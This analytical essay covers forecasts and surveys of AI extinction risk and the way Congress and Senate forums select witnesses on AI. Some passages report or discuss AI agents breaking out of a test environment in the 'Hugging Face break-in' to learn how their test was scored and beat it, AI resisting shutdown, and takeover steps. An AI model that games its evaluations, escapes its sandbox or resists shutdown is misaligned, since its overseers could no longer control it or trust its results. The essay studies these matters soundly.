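Unlike a survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument would change people's minds. It ran from June to October 2022, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams and explained their reasoning to people who disagreed.

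Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, AI experts gave 12% and superforecasters about 2%.

Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were a random sample. Experts who choose to spend a summer forecasting human extinction probably worry about it more than colleagues who choose not to. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on short-range questions, and accuracy on those is only weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

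The institute then tried a more intensive approach, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). It was an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants were split between sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and AI specialists who were worried about catastrophe.

Over about eight weeks in 2023, the two sides read and discussed each other's arguments. They also looked for short-term cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's views about the risk by 2100. For each possible crux, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and what their estimate of the risk would be after a yes and after a no. A question is a good crux if its answer is uncertain and learning it would greatly change one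 side's estimate of the risk.

Neither side moved much. The worried group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. One of the best short-term cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

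That seems very little for such an alarming discovery, partly because the sceptics started from such a low estimate. A sceptic whose estimate rose tenfold would go from 0.12% to 1.2%, still far below 20%. The participants also had to allow for the chance that the answer would be no.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. So the sceptics also thought AI was dangerous, but they doubted that it would do the worst damage within this century, partly because they expected slower progress and more time for people to respond.

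The experiment is strong evidence that these two camps do not disagree only because they misunderstand each other, since each had weeks to learn what the other thought. It is weaker evidence about other people, because the organisers chose participants who disagreed, and many had thought about the subject for years. A legislator who has never considered the subject may be easier to persuade.

The institute now also runs a standing panel of experts, who answer new questions about AI every few months. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked panel members for a range of possible outcomes as well as a single best guess. This let them divide the total spread of forecasts into two parts:

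total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' central forecasts.

Murphy and colleagues found that, across all their questions, uncertainty within individual forecasts and disagreement between forecasts each accounted for roughly half of the total variance. For example, suppose one expert expects a milestone in 2035 and another expects it in 2045, each with a standard deviation of five years. The variance within each forecast is 25. The central forecasts are each five years from their average of 2040, so the variance between them is also 25.

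This means experts are about as unsure of their own forecasts as they are divided from one another. A debate between two confident speakers would show an audience the disagreement but not the uncertainty. Heads of AI companies were also saying that superintelligence was imminent, while most of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress. A forum that hears only from company heads will therefore get an unusually fast forecast.

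In late spring 2026 the institute asked about the chance of an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population. That would mean more than 800 million deaths, but it is a catastrophic rather than an existential risk. A Bloomberg article, in a Greek reprint on Insider.gr, calls the institute's polls the best attempt available at forecasting AI. The article says nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that it probably won't, but the odds are still worryingly high.

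### The beliefs behind the numbers

Two researchers can both put the risk at 5% for different reasons, so probabilities alone cannot explain a disagreement. Field emailed a survey about these reasons to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 111 (about 10%) replied, and 87 reached the final third of the survey. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed with nine statements, drawn from Field's 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, rather than giving probabilities.

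Some 77% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that people exaggerate a danger and want someone to work on it, but a debate between a worried side and a sceptical side leaves out that view.

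Respondents who expected future AI to be a tool "without own goals or drives" (37% of the sample) were more likely to think that people could always switch off a badly behaved system (35% of the sample) and that the risks were overstated. Field calls this outlook "AI as controllable tool" and contrasts it with "AI as uncontrollable agent", whose holders expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Views on the off switch also varied with how soon respondents wanted AI that beats the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on the claim that people could always turn AI off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

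Field also tested whether people knew four terms from AI-safety research, including "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the argument that AI would resist shutdown whatever its goal. Only 21% knew this term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

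That may be true of some sceptics, but the survey gives only weak support for it. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers were the most worried group and knew the terms best, but there were very few of them. There were apparently just seven, since all nine of their average scores are whole numbers divided by seven, after rounding.

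A reading test did not support the explanation either. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short passages: a summary of the dangers by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field thinks this shows how firmly people hold their views. But the test could easily have missed a real effect, because each passage had only about 22 readers and reading one short text does not give someone knowledge of a field.

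### Taking the arguments apart

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for cruxes in existing interviews rather than questioning people themselves. They started with transcripts from the Lex Fridman Podcast, where many prominent people have discussed AI in long interviews, and covered episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

Three language models did most of the work. Two of them separately summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, then broke the summary into conclusions and the premises that supported them. The third compared the two versions with the source and settled on a final one. The models gave each premise one of five labels:

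- factual, about what is or was the case;
- forecast, about what will happen;
- causal, about what leads to what;
- definitional, about what a word covers;
- evaluative, about what is good or bad.

They also filled in premises that the argument needed but the guest had left unstated. Each optimistic argument about existential risk was then paired with each pessimistic one from a different person, which produced 9,182 pairs. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 82% of the pairs and searched for the premises on which those arguments clashed. They labeled a clash a "root" if it would remain after the other disagreements were resolved.

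One of the pairs is LeCun and Yampolskiy, who appeared in different episodes. LeCun argued that if someone uses AI to manipulate people, everyone's personal AI assistant will block the attempt as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He said that countermeasures have followed past breakthroughs and that new techniques spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy argued that controlling AI permanently would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more while rewriting itself. He added that humanity would not get a second chance after extinction.

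Koçak and colleagues trace this dispute to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to a disaster from which nobody recovers. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, so a forum would learn very little by asking them to defend their values.

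Much the same pattern held across all the pairs that disagreed about existential risk.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Guests spent much of their time on facts, but comparatively few of their disagreements began there. About two-thirds began with a causal claim or a forecast. The worried guests most often argued that a superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, or that the technology would outpace human oversight. The optimists replied that no credible near-term path to superintelligence exists, or that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, whereas animals evolved. This resembles the split Field found between AI as a tool and AI as an agent, which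 is encouraging because the two studies used different methods.

Koçak and colleagues address the objection that their method will miss values because people rarely state them in transcripts. They report that 42.5% of the evaluative premises their models found were unstated. When they ran the same procedure on arguments about AI companions, values made up about a third of the disagreements, so the method can detect a clash of values where there is one. They note that the adversarial collaboration, in which people had weeks to bring hidden values into the open, also pointed to causal beliefs and forecasts as the source of disagreement, rather than moral conflict.

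A critic such as Gebru might point to a more serious gap. Someone who objects to the topic itself may never offer a conclusion about existential risk for the models to compare. The count would then leave out the disagreement over which harms deserve attention, where values matter most.

The 9,182 pairs are also narrower evidence than their number might suggest. They come from 193 conclusions by guests whom one host chose to invite, and a talkative guest is counted many times. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. That is a good result, but the check did not cover the later sorting of disagreements into types.

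### How the shorter-range forecasts turned out

Koçak and colleagues draw the hopeful conclusion from their results that new evidence can settle disagreements about forecasts and research can narrow disagreements about causes, although conflicts over values need negotiation. Some of the evidence about forecasts is now available.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In a later review of the forecasts, the institute found that across four AI benchmarks, including this one, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%,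 and experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it more.

AI researchers also revised their forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, moving the date by which they saw an even chance of machines beating people at every task from 2060 to 2047. A forecast that can change by 13 years in one year is an unreliable basis for a law that depends on the date.

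These misses should count against anyone whose confidence depends on expecting slow progress. They count less against LeCun's claim that good AI systems would contain bad ones, because that claim is about what capable systems would do, not when they will arrive. They also don't show that the worried experts were right about extinction, since someone can correctly predict how fast a technology will develop and still misjudge its dangers.

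The Hugging Face break-in bears more directly on the crux about copying, resources and shutdown. METR and Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation, investigated it at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania reports that they found about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how their test was scored and beat it. Agents that leave a closed test environment and work together are closer to what the worried group feared than any example the participants had in 2023. But the incident does not settle the crux, because breaking into a company to beat a test is not the same as surviving independently and resisting shutdown.

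There is little sign so far that events have transformed researchers' views. Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. That share is within the 38–51% range that AI Impacts found for extinction or disempowerment in 2023, although "catastrophe" is a looser term and should attract higher numbers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% of those polled by Cybernews expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The Cybernews poll had few respondents, and its recruitment method and questions differed from those of AI Impacts,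 so the comparison could hide a real change in either direction.

Some forecasts of severe harm can be checked soon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. The experts thought 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. If each chance were exactly 10%, the expected number of catastrophic outcomes would be about two.

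By 2030 it should therefore be possible to check whether these experts were far too pessimistic. But the study sets a low threshold for a catastrophe. Its examples are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina caused more financial damage than that. Two such disasters would prove the experts' forecasts right without showing whether AI could end humanity.

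## Who is invited to speak

In the AI Impacts surveys, the typical researcher put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or 10%. A lawmaker could attend many hearings without hearing from a witness who holds that view, because committees choose their witnesses, and a chair with firm opinions about AI can easily find distinguished scientists who share them.

### How committees choose witnesses

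In the US Congress, a committee's chair has the final say over who testifies, according to Ban, Park and You's *How Are Politicians Informed?* Other members and their staff suggest names, and the rules set no limit on the number of witnesses. The minority party on a House committee can call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if most of its committee members ask before the hearing ends, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025). *Senate Committee Hearings* (Davis, 2007) describes a similar right on every Senate committee except Appropriations.

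Minority members seldom invoke the House rule formally, because chairs usually agree to some of their witnesses in advance. Penny Hill's *House Committee Hearings* (2013), which summarises an older edition of the same guide, calls the rule a "backstop". An unwilling chair can still make the extra day worth very little. According to Brookings' *The minority witness rule explained* (2019), the chair can postpone it, limit questions to five minutes per member, and use part of the day for the majority's witnesses.

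The rule protects political parties, but not necessarily scientific opinions. In May 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation and American leadership. R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* reports that witnesses from the US Chamber of Commerce and R Street, a free-market think tank, planned to warn that regulation would stifle innovation. The Democrats' witness planned to defend state laws as the only protection against abuses by big technology companies. Both parties had witnesses, but the dispute between them was not about extinction.

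Invited witnesses can refuse to testify. A committee can subpoena them, but the Congressional Research Service (2007) points out that the committee doesn't have to do so for a witness the minority wants. The minority rarely has the votes to force a subpoena, so a company can avoid the minority's questions if the majority chooses not to issue one.

Committees of the British House of Commons publish a call for written evidence that anyone can answer, then decide whom to question in person. They can summon people but have little power over anyone who stays abroad. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, turned down repeated invitations from a committee investigating disinformation. Most of the largest AI developers are American, so British MPs depend partly on their willingness to appear. Four AI companies did send representatives to the business committee's inquiry in October 2026.

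### Six decades of witness lists

Ban and colleagues (*American Political Science Review*, 2023) collected the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. Federal officials made up 25% of the witnesses the researchers could classify. Businesses, including farm groups and trade associations, supplied 17%, universities and think tanks 8.5%, other non-profits 7.5%, and labour unions 2.3%. Fewer than 3% were private citizens.

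Who gets invited depends on why the chair has called the hearing. When House committees had no bill in front of them, they invited relatively more officials, researchers and corporations. Once they had a bill, they invited more people from a wider range of groups, especially unions, trade associations and membership organisations. Ban and colleagues think committees hold hearings without a bill to learn about a subject, and hearings on a bill to find out who supports it and to build a case for it. Scientists who doubt the premise of Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence may therefore find it harder to get invited to a hearing on that bill than to a general hearing on AI risk.

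Ban and colleagues also counted words associated with analysis, such as those people use to reason about causes. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The gap was only about 32 words in a typical testimony of 1,923. A word count also doesn't measure the quality of the analysis, so Hinton and LeCun, who disagree about the risk, might score the same.

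The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972, wrote reports on new technologies, and its staff helped committees weigh competing expert opinions. A new Republican majority in the House abolished it in 1995. Afterwards, the share of researchers among witnesses fell by at least 24% at the committees that had relied on it, relative to other committees. Ban and colleagues suggest that these committees had lost the people who knew which scientists to ask. The comparison rests on just two committees, but one of them, Energy and Commerce, was the parent of the subcommittee that heard from the Chamber of Commerce and R Street 30 years later.

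When the president's party did not control the House, committees invited fewer officials, who might speak for the president, and more researchers. Researchers' share of witnesses was two percentage points higher, or one extra researcher in every 50 witnesses. If that pattern holds, committees should call slightly more researchers once Democrats take over Congress in January 2027.

These figures don't measure opinions on AI. They end in 2018 and classify people by employer, so professors who fear extinction are counted together with professors who find the idea absurd.

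### Ten panels on AI

The ten panels below include the most prominent to address national or international bodies on extreme risks from AI, and two from hearings on AI policy that set the subject aside. The last column shows whether the known speakers included anyone who publicly doubted that AI could cause extinction.

| Date | Body | Speakers | Known sceptic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | University: Bengio, Stuart Russell. Developer: Amodei | No |
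| 13 September 2023 | First Senate AI Insight Forum (closed) | Mostly heads of technology companies, including Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg. Also unions, civil society and one university researcher | Yes, Zuckerberg |
| 19 September 2023 | Senate Intelligence Committee | Developer: LeCun (Meta). University and think tank: Jeffrey Ding, Benjamin Jensen | Yes, LeCun |
| 6 December 2023 | Eighth Senate AI Insight Forum (closed) | 17 people from developers, other companies, universities, a safety organisation, civil society and a union body | Yes, several |
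| 21 May 2025 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee | Business lobby, think tank, investor, one witness for the Democrats | Not the subject |
| 3 March 2026 | Senate Commerce subcommittee | Industry | Not the subject |
| Late April 2026 | Sanders's public panel | University: Max Tegmark, David Krueger. Safety institute: Zeng Yi | No |
| 16 September 2026 | Sanders's closed briefing (as planned) | University: Hinton, Tegmark. Independent: Cotra | No |
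| 23 September 2026 | UN Security Council | Developers: Altman, Amodei | None identified |
| From 13 October 2026 | Commons business committee | Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, four AI companies, officials | None identified |

All the witnesses at the July 2023 hearing regarded advanced AI as a grave danger (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). *Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer to hold secret meeting with AI leaders* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2023) lists the guests expected at the first Insight Forum. Zuckerberg, who was among them, counts as a sceptic because he had called predictions of doomsday irresponsible in 2017. Six days after the forum, LeCun, who then worked for Zuckerberg, appeared before the Intelligence Committee with two specialists in AI and national security.

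The March 2026 hearing was titled "Less Hype, More Help". Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes it as a deliberate attempt to shift the debate from doomsday to uses of AI in healthcare, manufacturing and robotics.

Sanders's April panel included nobody who was likely to say that people were exaggerating the danger from AI. When he asked his guests about this, they told him the danger was real. The main account of the panel, Citizen Portal's *Sen. Sanders panelizes experts who say runaway AI could threaten humanity* (2026), was written by a computer and may contain errors. For example, it calls the head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance "Zhang Yi", probably a mistake for Zeng Yi.

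His closed briefing in September had the same weakness. The Next Web described its three speakers as having no direct stake in how Congress writes the rules. They may have no financial stake, but Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules. Cotra was a more interesting choice, because her work on the Hugging Face break-in let her give senators facts about an incident as well as an opinion about the future. A week later, according to the Associated Press, Altman and Amodei warned the UN Security Council about the technology their companies were building.

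Lawmakers who feared a catastrophe generally invited people who shared that fear, while those who wanted to promote the industry invited people with other things to discuss. Hearing both kinds of panel need not mislead anyone, but a senator who attends only one could easily conclude that scientists agree, or that only cranks worry about extinction. Of the ten panels listed, only the two Insight Forums are known to have brought together prominent people from both sides. Because the ten were chosen for their relevance, they cannot show how common one-sided panels are.

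### The Senate's forum on doomsday scenarios

Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators held nine private AI Insight Forums in the autumn of 2023. Schumer thought traditional hearings were not enough for the subject, according to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, also noted that AI did not fall under any single committee. After the first forum, Schumer praised the guests for talking to each other "unvarnished", as Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* records.

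By late November, unions had supplied 13 of the 127 attendees. That 10% share was more than four times their usual share of congressional witnesses.

The eighth forum, on 6 December, dealt with "doomsday scenarios". Two of its 17 guests came from frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Five came from other companies or investment firms, five from universities, one from a safety organisation, and four from think tanks, advocacy groups or unions. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) set aside an hour for the risks and an hour for solutions. He also asked the guests for new metaphors, because he had heard enough about fire, electricity and nuclear power. Two of the statements submitted beforehand made similar comparisons. Andrew Ng, who runs the investment firm AI Fund, compared AI to electricity, and Bengio compared it to uranium.

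Schumer began by asking everyone for their p(doom) and "p(hope)" in thirty seconds or less, which left little time to explain what event or period their figure covered. Several guests said zero, while Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a double-digit figure. But he told Miller that the odds of a coin flip and of Russian roulette were both unacceptable. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do.

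Because the forum was private, it is hard to check who corrected whom. In *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, Martin Casado (2023) of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz addressed the worry that nobody can explain how AI models reach their conclusions, claiming that recent advances had "now solved this problem". Russell (2023) told the same forum in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that the models' internal workings "remain a mystery". Russell was right, since researchers in 2023 could explain only fragments of what a large model did. A few minutes of public cross-examination might have settled this factual question.

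*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, released by Schumer's office, lists statements from 15 of the 17 guests, which show what they came to say. Their replies to each other are recorded mainly in what they told reporters afterwards. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reports that the guests saw a clear divide over the extent of the danger.

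Schumer nevertheless closed with four points on which he thought everyone could agree (*Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, 2023). One was that research on alignment (making AI do what people intend) was "key to decreasing existential risk", although Ng had written that he saw no plausible path to extinction. Another was that open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, could help make AI safer if the leading companies were more open. But Bengio had warned in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that publishing the most capable models could lead to a catastrophe. The guests may have softened their views over the two hours, but it seems more likely that Schumer overestimated how much they agreed.

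Perhaps the forum's most serious limitation was its audience. Apart from the four hosts, only two senators attended any of it.

### Two statements, premise by premise

Bourgon and Hodan Omaar, a think tank analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), both defined the danger clearly enough that readers can compare their arguments.

Bourgon and Omaar differed first on when AI might surpass people. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, thought developers would probably soon build systems that outperform humans at most cognitive tasks. He admitted that such forecasts are difficult, but pointed out that in games such as chess, AI had passed human ability quickly and kept improving. Omaar (2023) gave no date. She objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which she thought made scientists sound reckless and the debate sound religious. Her complaint about the language is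 fair, but it doesn't settle whether such systems will be built.

The next premise is that people would lose control of such a system. Bourgon argued that engineers "grow" modern AI rather than design it, so they don't know why it does what it does and can't reliably give it goals. He thought human extinction was the most likely outcome if companies built smarter-than-human AI before solving that problem. Omaar did not try to refute this. She described how very advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe by accident, through deliberate misuse, or by destabilising nuclear deterrence. She treated all three as hypothetical and wrote that policymakers could not know which experts were right.

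Both then used analogies. Bourgon said that humans had driven many other species to extinction without hating them, simply by pursuing human goals. Omaar cited the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she thought halting physics research would have been a mistake.

Neither analogy proves much. Humans, unlike AI, evolved to compete for food and territory. Physicists had a good reason to dismiss the black-hole fear, because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years. There is no comparable evidence that machines smarter than people would be safe. Omaar herself warned against concluding from the collider example that policymakers could ignore risks.

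The most important difference between Omaar and Bourgon was what they wanted the government to do. Omaar proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would design tests for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly as capable as a person in every area, and prepare a plan for when someone built it. Companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report what they knew. Bourgon wanted licences for the most advanced AI development, controls on the chips that train AI, and an international agreement not to build smarter-than-human systems until scientists broadly agreed it was safe.

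Omaar's plan works only if there is time to respond after the test comes back positive. Bourgon thought loss of control would probably follow soon after such a system became possible, in which case the institute's warning would come too late. If he was wrong, his plan would delay a valuable technology and require governments to monitor computing worldwide for little benefit. Their main disagreement is over how much time the warning would give, and neither statement contained much evidence about this. But both wanted better tests for dangerous or very advanced capabilities, so a committee could have started with those.

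Ng put forward a much bolder case against the extinction claim. Ng, in *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, broke a takeover into three steps and gave each a probability:

- a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (1 in 1,000);
- no other leading AI system raises the alarm or stops it (1 in 100);
- it obtains the means to kill everyone (1 in 100).

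Multiplying these figures gives a risk of 1 in 10 million over a century. Laying out the calculation this way lets critics see which step they disagree with. Each later figure has to be the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If the leading systems share a flaw, the others may fail to raise the alarm, and an AI clever enough to evade them all may also be clever enough to obtain weapons. Even if Ng is right about the first step, giving each of the last two a probability of one half raises the risk to 1 in 4,000.

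The first step is also open to question. Ng supported his estimate by writing that current systems already know people want them to obey the law. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that a system can know this and still break the law. Ng said his numbers were hypothetical and called for government agencies to estimate them properly, which Bourgon could readily have accepted.

Janet Haven, head of the research institute Data & Society, rejected the premise of the meeting. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she called hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable" and pointed to biased medical treatment and wrongful arrests that were already happening. She argued that laws against these harms would also require testing and reporting and give people the right not to use a system, all of which would help if a greater danger appeared. This is a good argument for starting with present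 harms, but it assumes that people would notice the greater danger early enough to use the new rules against it.

### Whose interests?

Almost everyone at the forum could accuse someone else of having a motive. Russell told Miller that the people who gave a p(doom) of zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI, and that he was a little surprised the senators had invited them. Casado's firm invests in AI start-ups, which new rules could hurt.

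Ng and Casado made the opposite accusation, that large companies exaggerate the danger to obtain rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, which economists call regulatory capture. Ng added that non-profits raise money to fight "phantoms they conjured" and that individuals earn speaking fees by frightening people.

Neither accusation explains everyone's position. If money made people deny the risk, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic should deny it most strongly, yet they publicly warn of catastrophe. If companies invented the risk to hold back their rivals, it is hard to explain why Bengio and Russell agree with them, and harder to explain why Bourgon wants to stop the same companies from building their most ambitious products. Guests told Miller that attendees quickly dismissed the theory of regulatory capture, but this is weak evidence against it because two attendees had just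 stated it in writing.

A better test for capture is to look at which rules a company supports. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory national rules built around requirements it says it already meets. Meanwhile, a political fund that OpenAI's president helps finance was spending money to oppose state regulation. That combination would suit a large company, whatever its leaders believe about extinction. Ng's proposals deserve the same scrutiny, since he wanted stricter rules for companies with many users and lighter ones for start-ups, which his firm invests in.

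Interests can also shape a witness list without anyone being dishonest. A safety charity that decided AI was harmless would soon lose its donors and stop appearing at hearings. An investor who decided AI was likely to kill everyone would probably stop investing in it and no longer testify as an industry expert. Both groups would therefore be made up largely of people whose opinions are sincere but predictable. Researchers have the same problem. Bengio proposed publicly funded laboratories of the kind he might advise, and Russell works on the control problem he wants governments to take seriously.

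Excluding everyone with an interest would leave almost nobody who understands the technology, so disclosure is more practical. The House already requires witnesses from outside government to declare relevant federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not private donations. A committee chair could ask witnesses to disclose those too, and could ask companies how much each rule they support would cost their smaller rivals.

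### Who is missing

None of the 17 guests at the doomsday forum was a federal official, although officials are the largest group of witnesses in Congress. Bourgon and Ng both wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but nobody from the agency was there to explain how it could use the money.

The first forum drew complaints that it had too few researchers. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* (2023) counted only three guests who were researchers, ethicists or advocates, and one of them was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Deborah Raji of Berkeley, another of the three, suspected that officials wrongly thought academics and civil society knew less about the technology than company heads did. Miller thought the ninth forum, on national security, was perhaps the least balanced. Its 21 guests came mostly from technology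 and defence companies, with only two from civil liberties groups and one from a union.

People with moderate views are harder to count, but the debate format puts them at a disadvantage. An organiser who wants a lively debate has little reason to invite the kind of researcher Field found, who thinks the risks deserve concern but are overstated, because that researcher would partly agree with both sides.

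Ordinary citizens rarely appear. Haven told the senators that Congress should give Americans a say in the technology that affects them, but all 17 people at the table represented organisations.

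## How disagreement is handled in legislative hearings

Witnesses at a congressional hearing address the members, who decide who speaks and about what. Witnesses who disagree may therefore testify at the same hearing without arguing with each other.

### What the format rewards

Each member has a fixed time, usually five minutes, for both questions and answers. A member who asks how AI might escape human control could use the whole turn on one witness's reply. Short questions and yes-or-no questions are less likely to use up the time. When the time runs out, the next member often starts on a different subject.

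In court, a lawyer who has studied an expert's report can question that expert at length and keep returning to the same weak point. Witnesses in Congress have no right to question each other. House rules allow longer rounds of questioning, including by committee staff, but committees mostly use them for investigations.

Without cross-examination, the person best able to raise an objection has to wait for a member to ask, which makes it harder for a layperson to apply Goldman's test of whether an expert can answer it.

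Members also have reasons to grandstand. The political scientist Ju Yeon Park, who has measured grandstanding in thousands of House hearings, argues that members grandstand more when they have little power to legislate, because a speech can still impress their intended audience. She has also found that members who grandstand more tend to do better at the next election.

Some performances at hearings do inform people. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing in May 2023 with an AI imitation of his own voice, and everyone in the room could judge how convincing it was (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, official transcript). Two years later, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix*, a film about machines that have enslaved humanity (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). The clip held people's attention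 but was not evidence about real AI.

Witnesses also prepare their lines. Kokotajlo told senators in September 2026 that a company might think it had solved a safety problem when it had only applied "some duct tape that will fall off later". Gioino reported that he used almost the same words in New York five days later. Repeating a good line to a new audience is reasonable, but a witness who has come to deliver a message has less time to respond to other witnesses.

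### May 2023: a question about extinction becomes a question about jobs

The witnesses before Blumenthal's Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023 were Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who has founded AI companies. Each member had seven minutes. Blumenthal read out a sentence from Altman's blog, written in 2015, that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but he did not give the source. He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he said was his own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman what his was.

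Altman accepted the change of subject. He said the effect on jobs would be significant but hard to predict, and that he expected future jobs to be better. He also told senators to think of GPT-4, then his company's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature".

Field's survey later found that whether AI is a tool or an agent with its own drives is close to the centre of the dispute. But Altman was describing GPT-4, and the sentence Blumenthal had read out was about superhuman machines, so a person could think GPT-4 is only a tool and still fear what companies build next.

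Montgomery answered the question about jobs by discussing worker training. Marcus then said, "I don't know if I'm allowed to do this," and told Blumenthal that he did not think Altman's worst fear was employment and that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Blumenthal asked Altman to respond, and Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

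Altman did not mention extinction or explain how the harm might happen. Blumenthal thanked him, and the next senator, Josh Hawley, asked about elections. Two weeks later Altman signed the statement on extinction risk from AI.

Marcus was not promoting a doomsday theory of his own. He told the senators that AI as capable as people might be 50 years away. He only wanted Altman to answer the question. Blumenthal, the chair, backed him, but Altman gave a vaguer warning than the one Blumenthal had read out.

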